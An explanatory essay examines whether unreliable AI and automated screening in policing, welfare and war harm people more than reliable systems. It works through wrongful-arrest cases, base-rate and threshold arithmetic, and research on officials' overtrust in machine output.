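# When unreliable AI is more dangerous than reliable AI in the hands of the state

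## What does the claim say, and what counts as unreliable AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), and simpler software often called AI, to help decide whom to arrest, whose benefits to stop and, in war, what to bomb. In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, after face recognition software returned her photo as a lead in a string of bank thefts in North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, she had never been to that state. She got out of jail on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, but by then she had lost her home and her car (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

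Many warnings about AI concern systems that would be too capable. Cases like hers have prompted a different claim, that where the state can use force against the people a system picks out, the system's limitations may harm them more than its capabilities.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus gave an early, plain statement of the idea in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in the spring of 2023. He coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, with access to the outside world. He argued that intelligence matters less than power, since one fool with the nuclear codes could do more damage than any number of geniuses without them. Marcus was thinking mostly of fraudsters and terrorists getting hold of language models. But a state already has the police, the payment systems and the army, so a mediocre system in its hands starts with the access that worried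 him.

### The terms

A coercive setting is one in which the state can arrest, detain, fine or kill the person a system flags, or cut off their income. A police force that searches a database of mugshots for a suspect's face is using AI in a coercive setting, while a city that uses software to time its traffic lights is not.

Reliability means how often a system's output is right under the conditions in which people actually use it, and capability means what the system can do at its best. Face recognition software that picks the right person out of millions from a sharp passport photo has shown capability. Its reliability in a police station depends on how often it identifies the right person from images such as grainy stills from shop cameras. Engineers define reliability more strictly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a claim of reliability to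 specify the intended function, the period and the operating conditions, and to include evidence. It treats average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, as a measure of capability only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends.

A highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within the narrow range of tasks it suits, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, and scored them on qualities that an average success rate does not show, such as whether a model gives the same result twice and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They found that reliability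 had improved only slightly over two years of large gains in capability. The distinction between capability and reliability still holds, but the size of the gap may now be different, because stronger models have come out since, and it may also differ in policing and welfare, which the tests did not cover.

A British example shows how much the conditions of use can affect a method's results. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared its Child Benefit records with travel data to find claimants who had apparently left the country. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 54% of the matches it investigated during a pilot, but in only 38% during the first full rollout. These figures count only confirmed cases, so the remaining matches were not all errors. Still, anyone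 who had judged the method by its pilot would have expected better results than the rollout produced.

An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. Police put a camera at the entrance to a railway station, and software compares every face with a list of wanted people. If the software flags an innocent commuter, that is a false positive, and if it fails to flag someone on the list, that is a false negative. In war, a false positive is a civilian or a civilian building that a system marks as a target. The base rate is the share of people screened whom the system is actually looking for, so if ten of the 100,000 people who pass the camera are on the list, the base rate is one in ten thousand. The software scores each comparison for similarity and reports a match when the score is above a set threshold. With a higher threshold, police stop fewer commuters but miss more wanted people, and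 a lower threshold has the opposite effect. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people whom the system has flagged correctly, and it depends on the base rate and on how often the software makes each kind of error at the chosen threshold.

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man for allegedly trying to lure a child. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. Their key evidence against his alibi was a face recognition match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, and the authorities later cleared him. A main cause of overtrust is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence.

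### Why coercion changes the stakes

Someone who buys a bad translation app deletes it and tells their friends. This works as crude quality control because the person who suffers the errors also chose the product. In a coercive setting, a police department or benefits office chooses the software, and the person it flags cannot decline. The European Union's legislators gave this as a reason for special rules in *Recital 59*, a passage explaining the purpose of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They describe a significant imbalance of power between police and the people they investigate, and warn that an inaccurate system may single people out wrongly. They add that suspects find it hard to learn how such a system works, and therefore to challenge its results in court.

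The harm also tends to come before the appeal. Lipps spent about half a year in custody before anyone accepted her bank records, though according to her own complaint, part of that time passed while Tennessee resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) begins with an older American case that took much longer to resolve. Brian Russell's case was one of more than 20,000 that a Michigan system called MIDAS wrongly flagged for unemployment benefit fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A successful appeal can return the money, but it does much less to undo the effects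 of a bankruptcy.

The state itself suffers little from these errors. The reporter Kate Payne (2026) writes in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a father in Jacksonville lost $45,000 as well as his liberty after a botched identification; a judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report survived. In Lipps's case, the police chief in Fargo, North Dakota, admitted errors and apologised to the community but not to her. Her lawyer told the reporter Harshawn Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that the city had never formally stated that she had no part in the thefts. HMRC, meanwhile, saved £60 million from the first rollout, according to the National Audit Office, which also found that HMRC had not considered the impact on claimants.

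This could change, at least in the United States. Lipps is suing for $10 million. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from personal liability, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Nobody has paid anything yet, and even a full victory would come years after the arrest.

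### How systems fail

"Unreliable" covers several different problems. Raji and colleagues sorted them using a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. A functionality failure, in this sense, is harm caused by a system not doing what its users believe it does. Because the cases come from press coverage, they are a good guide to the kinds of failure that exist but not to how common each kind is.

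Some tasks are impossible however well a system is engineered. Predictive policing, which tries to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, is arguably one of them, because nobody has accurate data on when and where crimes occur. Police have records only of what victims report and what patrols find. Engineering failures are mistakes in design or construction, including missing safeguards. Idaho, for example, set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty, and officials who reviewed appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's result.

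Failures after deployment appear only when a system is used in conditions its designers did not plan for. Police in Las Vegas, for example, used unsuitable photos in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year. Failures of communication give the buyer a false idea of the product. Amazon promoted its face recognition service, Rekognition, with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%. The American Civil Liberties Union then ran the service at its default setting and got false matches for 28 members of Congress. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%, but at least one police client had not known that the default needed changing.

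Sorting these failures matters because they have different remedies. Better data might have fixed Idaho's formula, but a better camera would not improve a forecast based on the wrong kind of crime records. Sorting also helps with the arrest cases, where a search tool that returns people who resemble a photo may be working exactly as its makers intended. It fails only when a detective treats a match as an identification and goes straight to a warrant. Whether to blame the software or the detective is partly a matter of preference. The definition of reliability used here does not depend on the answer, because it covers the tool's output in actual use, including when photos are bad and detectives are hurried.

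### Fixed rules, data matching and the word "AI"

Several of the leading cases, especially in welfare, involve no machine learning. HMRC's exercise used data matching, which compares two sets of records by fixed rules and flags the people whose entries disagree. Raji and colleagues say that not all automated benefit systems rely on machine learning. They cite Richardson, who found that many systems that public agencies describe as intelligent are simple models built on hand-written rules of thumb.

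European law would not count much of this as AI. Under the AI Act's *Recital 12*, the definition of AI should not cover systems that run on rules defined solely by people. An AI system must be able to infer, which means deriving a model or an output from data in a way that goes beyond basic processing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that filters a database by set criteria and software that always predicts the historical average. Yet expert systems count as AI, even though they apply rules that programmers have taken down from human specialists, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Britain is not bound by any of this, but under the same definition a plain comparison of benefit and travel records would probably not be AI.

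These cases still belong in the argument because they harm people in the same way. A machine flags someone, an official acts on the flag, and the person flagged has to prove the machine wrong, however the machine produced the flag. If anything, errors in a fixed rule should be easier to catch, since an official can read the rule and see where it will go wrong. When agencies miss those errors, it is hard to be confident that they will do better with a model that nobody can read.

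Such cases are good evidence about trust, appeals and who bears the consequences of errors, but they are nearly worthless as evidence about how often a modern face recognition system or language model errs. They also suggest that some of what people blame on AI is an older administrative problem that would exist without machine learning.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that unreliable AI is the greater danger may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

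The fixed-use version of the claim holds everything constant except the errors. If the same police force runs the same number of searches and acts on the results in the same way, more errors mean more harm. This is nearly trivial for false positives. False negatives are different where the law itself is unjust, because a system that fails to spot a dissident can spare that person and harm only the regime.

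The trust version holds that a mediocre system that officials trust does more harm than one that is plainly bad or very good. The reasoning is that the harm depends on both how many outputs are wrong and how many of those officials act on. Officials soon learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong, and blind faith in one that is almost never wrong does little harm. The most harm comes from a system that is right often enough to earn officials' trust but still makes many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues adopt a related principle from safety engineering, which prefers frequent failures that users can predict to rare ones that surprise everyone.

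This assumes that officials notice when a system is plainly bad, and some of the record suggests otherwise. Raji and colleagues mention a face recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. They also describe how a testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests that foreign students had taken in Britain. It classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling the visas of everyone whose test ETS had called invalid, 58% of the total. So the trust version needs evidence of how far officials' reliance on a system follows its record, and what happens to that reliance when the errors become obvious.

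The overall version, the most ambitious, says that unreliable systems do more harm than reliable ones even after counting what states would do with the reliable ones. It recognizes that reliability can change how a state uses a system. A government whose face recognition works may scan crowds that it would otherwise have left alone, and if it wants to find the people who attended a protest, each correct match is a harm. Neither of the early statements goes this far. Marcus declined to rank the risks and said that there was enough risk to go around. Raji and colleagues argue that whether a system works should be settled before other questions, which leaves open how large the harms are. To support the overall version, someone would have to compare the harm to people like Lipps, whom a system wrongly picked out, with the harm to people whom a better system would have found correctly but the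 state should never have been looking for.

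## How does an error rate turn into wrongful accusations?

Every version of the claim depends on how many innocent people a system flags, and the error rate alone doesn't determine that number. A false positive rate of 1% can lead to a handful of wrongful accusations or to thousands, depending on how many people the state screens and how rare the guilty are among them.

### The base-rate calculation

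Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people for fraud, of whom 1,000 are guilty and 999,000 are innocent. If the system catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, it flags 900 guilty people and 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the people it flags are guilty.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of the guilty whom the system catches, and f for the false positive rate. Someone picked at random from the people screened has a probability of sb of being both guilty and flagged, and a probability of f(1 − b) of being innocent and flagged. The positive predictive value is the share of all flags that fall on guilty people, so

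positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If engineers cut f to 0.1%, so that the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces 999 false flags alongside the same 900 correct ones, and only about 47% of its flags are right. To make 90% of the flags right, the engineers would have to cut f to about 0.01%.

Even if a system flags only 1% of innocent people, someone it flags may still be more likely innocent than guilty when few of the people it checks are guilty. Concluding that the person is 99% likely to be guilty is the prosecutor's fallacy. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report on statistical evidence against doctors and nurses, illustrates this fallacy with the same numbers, applied to a test for a rare disease. Before the test, the odds are 999 to 1 against the patient having the disease. A positive result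 is 90 times more likely for a sick person than for a healthy one. That is strong evidence, but it only shortens the odds to about 11 to 1 against.

The share of guilty people among those tested can matter more than the quality of the system. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated how the same lie detector test would perform on criminal suspects and on staff being screened at American security agencies. If half of the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. If one employee in a thousand is a threat, only about 0.4% of those who fail are threats. The Council used a simplified model and warned readers to trust only the rough size of such figures, but the gap is wide enough to remain large even if both figures are somewhat off. A police force that tries out a system on suspects and then uses it on a crowd should expect a similar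 drop in the share of flagged people who are guilty.

Mass screening at borders runs into the same problem. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) examined iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to detect travellers' lies automatically. If 50 travellers in 1,000 lied, the system would catch fewer than 40 of them and wrongly flag about 232 truthful travellers. Something close to the invented fraud case happened in Cardiff in 2017, when Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, 2,297 of the 2,470 flags were false, so only 7% were right. The software is long out of date, but its false positive rate was about 1.4%, which would not have seemed alarming on its own.

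Nobody knows the base rate before a screening starts, so nobody can calculate the positive predictive value with any confidence. Follow-up counts like HMRC's are valuable because they provide a direct estimate of the share of correct flags that doesn't depend on a guess about how many people were guilty.

### Moving the threshold

An agency with too many false flags can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more guilty people. Suppose that in the fraud case a higher threshold cuts f from 1% to 0.1% but also cuts the share of the guilty caught from 90% to 60%. The system would then flag 600 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so about 38% of its flags would be right. The number of guilty people it missed would rise from 100 to 400. Better engineering, unlike a change of threshold, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

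The National Research Council calls a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most of the guilty and "friendly" if it catches few. In its example, an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom 20 are serious security violators. A suspicious threshold that caught 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A friendly threshold would spare nearly all the loyal employees and might still deter some spies if nobody knew how lenient it was. The Council thought elected officials or their appointees should choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how one weighs catching a spy against ruining a career.

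In practice the police may have a large say in where the threshold is set, and they notice lost leads more readily than false ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for face searches to reduce bias in the results. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was withdrawn the following month. Judging whether the higher threshold was worthwhile would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which these percentages don't show.

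### Why laboratory accuracy seldom carries over

In these calculations, f is the share of innocent people whom the system flags in actual use. An advertised error rate may measure something else, such as the chance that software wrongly matches photos of two different people. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, note that the American government's face recognition tests for visas and borders report results at a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. A station camera compares every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, so if the list has 10,000 people, each innocent commuter is compared 10,000 times. At that rate, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. With a million people on the list, it is about 63%.

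Operators can compensate with a stricter threshold. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a live system used by two police forces, the system, at its recommended setting, falsely matched one in every 6,000 people against a list of 10,000, according to Computer Weekly. That is roughly one error in 60 million comparisons. Academic tests tend to use databases far smaller than real ones. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell as up to 10,000 strangers were added to a database of 202 people. Some real databases hold more than a billion people.

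Systems that look for suspicious patterns in records can flag innocent people by chance because there are so many combinations of indicators a person could match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. If the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, even though the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35.

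The false positive rate can also rise after purchase if an agency keeps adding data without raising the threshold. Another of Pollanen's examples is a border system that checks travellers against 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least five. Each indicator has a 1% chance of matching an innocent traveller. The system would flag fewer than 0.4% of innocent travellers at first, but more than half after about four years if the number of indicators grew by 50% a year. Pollanen did not test his model on a working surveillance system, and an agency would presumably notice the problem long before the fourth year. Still, a test passed at purchase is poor evidence of how accurate the system is once it holds several times as much data.

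Even a careful benchmark can understate the software's error rate. Dai and colleagues found that roughly one in ten people in IJB-C, a widely used set of test faces, also appeared in a large collection of faces used for training. To measure how much such overlap can distort a result, they tested a model on a different set of faces, in which they had flagged nearly nine in ten people as present in its training data. When they removed those people from the test and kept the same model, its miss rate rose 3.6 times at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times at one in a million. The distortion is presumably smaller where the overlap is only one in ten. Training lowers the similarity scores between different people in the training data, so a test full of those people makes a low threshold look safe. A police force that kept this threshold would get more false matches than the test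 indicated, and one that raised it would miss more suspects. IJB-C is also too small to measure very low error rates. At a false match rate of one in a million, it provides only about 2.7 million effectively independent comparisons, so the estimate depends on two or three false matches.

A worse photo can produce fewer false matches. For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a gallery of 167, keeping the threshold fixed. False positives were most common near the original image quality, while misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. Low contrast and excess brightness were exceptions and could produce many false positives. The experiment used one open-source program and a tiny gallery, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.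 Grainy photos are still risky, because some searches return a list of similar-looking people for a detective to go through, and if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on that list is innocent.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, such as passport checks, where the person cooperates. For surveillance images, it reports only that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure. An honest buyer would therefore have to put a wide range of error rates into the formula.

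### From false flags to people coerced

A false flag does its worst harm when somebody acts on it. A simple model adds this step. Let N be the number of people screened and c the share of false flags that checks catch in time, before an arrest or a stopped payment. The number of innocent people whom the state coerces is then

W = N(1 − b)f(1 − c)

The values of c below are invented for illustration. The model shows what would have to be true for a mediocre system to do more harm than a plainly bad one or a very good one, which is the trust version of the claim. Suppose three systems screen the same million people as before.

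| System | False positive rate (f) | False flags | Share caught by checks (c) | Innocent people coerced (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly bad | 1% | 9,990 | 95% | about 500 |
| Mediocre | 0.1% | 999 | 40% | about 600 |
| Very good | 0.01% | about 100 | 0% | about 100 |

Officials check nearly everything the plainly bad system flags, because they have learned that eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. They check the mediocre system much less. It produces a tenth as many false flags as the bad system, but the share that slips through is twelve times higher, 60% instead of 5%, so it does the most harm. The very good system does the least harm, even though nobody checks it.

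The peak disappears if the share of false flags that slips through only doubles at each step. At 5%, 10% and 20%, the three systems would lead to about 500, 100 and 20 people being wrongly coerced, so each gain in accuracy would reduce the harm. The share that slips through also can't exceed 100%, so a tenfold cut in errors can do net harm only if checks were catching more than 90% of false flags to begin with.

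The trust version therefore holds only if officials are very diligent about checking bad systems. The Home Office, which cancelled visas over the English tests, does not appear to have been that diligent. If nobody had checked the plainly bad system in the table, officials would have coerced all 9,990 innocent people it flagged, and almost any improvement in accuracy would have helped. So the trust version is weakest in the badly run agencies that produce some of the worst scandals.

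Checking could fall quickly elsewhere. Using the earlier figures, a flag from the bad system is right 8% of the time, one from the mediocre system 47%, and one from the very good system 90%. An innocent person flagged by the very good system has to persuade an official to doubt a flag that is right nine times out of ten. Officials' skill at checking may also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a formal model in which people learn from an AI's failures, so the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases they must work through themselves to stay competent. For radiologists in the model, that share is above nine in ten. Experiments and case records are needed to establish how officials actually behave, because the formula cannot.

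### The effect of wider use

The table assumes that N, the number of people screened, is fixed, but agencies seldom keep it fixed. If the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the agency responds by screening ten million people instead of one million, it will still produce 9,990 false flags. With the same checks, it will coerce as many innocent people as before.

The positive predictive value depends on who the extra nine million people are. If they are as likely to be guilty as the first million, the system also finds 9,000 guilty people, and 47% of its flags are correct. The agency could then say that it was accusing the same number of innocent people and catching ten times as many criminals. But agencies often begin with the people they have most reason to suspect, so those they add later may be less likely to be guilty. If the extra nine million included no guilty people, the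 agency would have used the whole improvement in accuracy to search innocent people. The system would produce about 10,000 false flags and the same 900 correct ones, and the positive predictive value would be back at 8%.

Police use need not expand dramatically to cancel out a fall in the error rate. The Federation of American Scientists says that in some evaluations of cooperative settings, error rates have roughly halved every two years. If police software improved as fast, a force that doubled its searches every two years would make about as many errors as before. More errors still mean more harm if nothing else changes, but use may not stay the same for long after a good system arrives.

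### What the model leaves out

W is a count of people, so someone police question for ten minutes adds as much to it as someone who spends months in jail. In the table, the very good system leads officials to coerce a sixth as many people as the mediocre one does. But it would do more total harm if officials trusted it enough to arrest people they would previously have questioned, and each arrest did more than six times as much harm as questioning.

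The model also leaves out the guilty people whom a system misses. Ford (2021) defends a similar choice in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that a miss leaves things as they would have been without the system, while a false positive creates a new danger. That is reasonable if the system is an addition to ordinary police work, but not if the police come to rely on it and drop other precautions, as the National Research Council feared would happen with lie detectors. A miss can then leave the public less safe than before.

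A single value of f can hide which groups bear the errors. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the face search software in Britain's Police National Database and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. If a group made up 5% of the people screened and had the highest of those rates, while everyone else had the lowest, the overall rate would be only about 0.3%, but nearly nine in ten false flags would fall on that group.

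Unequal surveillance can have a similar effect even if the software treats everyone alike. In one of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but the authorities watch one more closely, so its residents are four times as likely to match each indicator. The closely watched neighbourhood gets about 32,300 false alerts, against 1,400 in the other, a ratio of 23 to 1. Pollanen argues that only equal surveillance would fix this. Setting a higher threshold for the watched neighbourhood could even out the alerts, but the surveillance would still be unequal.

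### One shared system or many separate ones

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Suppose ten agencies each screen the same million people, and each has a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, about 95,000 innocent people get at least one false flag, but only about a hundred get three or more. If all ten agencies use the same system and the same data, about 10,000 innocent people get a false flag from every agency. The total number of false flags is about 100,000 in both cases, but the shared system concentrates them on far fewer people, who cannot get a different result from any of the ten agencies.

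*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this outcome homogenization and measures it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. The wider argument about "algorithmic monoculture" goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

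Most of this work concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), the main reply to it, points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The paper concedes that this isn't true if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed cutoff, because applicants then have more chances when employers use different algorithms. This exception is relevant to fraud and face-match flags, which usually work by a cutoff.

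One shared system can wrongly accuse fewer people than ten different ones. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, but one false flag can be enough to get an innocent person arrested, and ten systems give that person ten chances of being flagged. In the example, about 95,000 people are accused at least once under ten systems, compared with 10,000 under a shared one. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may be easier to inspect for discrimination. But a fault in a shared system appears everywhere at once. Many officials who err independently make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, while one bad update can send tens of thousands of people to an appeals office staffed for a few hundred, so c collapses when people need it most.

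Shared errors are most clearly harmful when one system is supposed to check another. If the state acted only when two systems both flagged someone, and each had a false positive rate of 1%, they would both flag 0.01% of innocent people, or about 100 in a million, as long as their errors were independent. If the second system repeated half of the first one's mistakes, they would both flag about 5,000.

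Language models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guesses. Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, seems to be part of the cause. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied ten model families as screeners of job applicants and found that post-training made the models agree more and widened the gaps between groups in how often applicants were rejected everywhere.

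Neither study tested AI in policing or benefits, and exam questions are very different from fraud cases. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that holds for the systems that states use, a second AI would catch a smaller share of the first one's false flags as both improved. Then c could fall along with f even if officials remained just as careful.

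## Why do officials act on outputs that are often wrong?

The trust version of the claim holds only if c, the share of false flags that officials catch in time, falls as software improves. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s that people check a machine less as it gets better. More than a hundred experiments have since examined how people treat a machine's advice, but few tested real officials.

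### How a wrong answer gets through

When a caseworker opens a benefit claim that software has marked as likely fraud, she starts from an answer and has to decide whether to disagree, instead of reading the payslips and bank statements and then forming a view. She may well stop reading once she finds something that fits the mark. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a description of this habit as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking".

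Agreeing with an output also takes less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

Boredom is another reason officials act on wrong outputs. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who supervise automatic equipment in factories and cockpits. Earlier studies had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. She concluded that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without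 noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in that a company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

Her operators were watching dials, so the half-hour limit probably matters more for an officer watching a live camera feed than for a caseworker, who has to make a decision about each file. But caseworkers have other work to do, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

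Complacency can partly be a sensible way to ration time. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always catches a wrong flag. An official using the plainly bad system from the earlier table, whose flags are right 8% of the time, finds a mistake about every 11 minutes of checking, while one using the very good system, whose flags are right 90% of the time, finds one about every 100 minutes. A busy official with the very good system will be tempted to spend that time on other work, although an innocent person it flags needs the check just as much.

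### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone war in which people often deferred to a robot's random advice. The 135 participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. After a humanoid robot gave a random opinion, the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

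The participants still used some judgement. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46%. They were also unsure from the start, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who can barely remember an image has some reason to accept a second opinion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unclear cases, such as a face in a grainy photo, than about cases where the official could look up the answer.

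Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones using guidance that was right half the time. Some believed the guidance came from AI, others from people. On average, participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They followed correct guidance much more often than incorrect guidance. But in the AI-guidance group, people who liked AI were worse at telling the faces apart, while trust in other people made no such difference in the human-guidance group.

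Experiments with newer AI assistants also find that showing people the AI's verdict is risky. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant, and the analysis covered cases where the model was unsure. People relied most on forms of help that raised their accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so these brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on hard questions, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

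Despite such results, people may still do better with AI than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to a summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gain. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, especially in decision-making tasks. A person who reviews an AI's decisions may therefore add errors as well as remove them.

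That average may be too gloomy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same experiments and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the difference was tentative. Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when people also got feedback. Officials in coercive settings often don't get it. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the appeal may succeed months later in front of someone else, and the caseworker who made the mistake may never hear about it.

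### Soldiers, caseworkers and police

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which might be wrong, and participants could change theirs. In a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, and their judgement about when to rely on it improved only with more experience.

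In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed the AI when it was wrong in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. Both rates are far below those in the drone simulation, probably because participants could check the aircraft's features themselves. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the comparison can't prove it, because the public had taken the test three years earlier and knew less about AI.

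The best evidence from working officials is more encouraging still. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being taken into foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically or investigate more of the high-scoring children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the families whose scores were available, with no rise in the overall number of investigations. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led workers to look harder at information it did not include, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate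 that following the score alone would have produced worse results.

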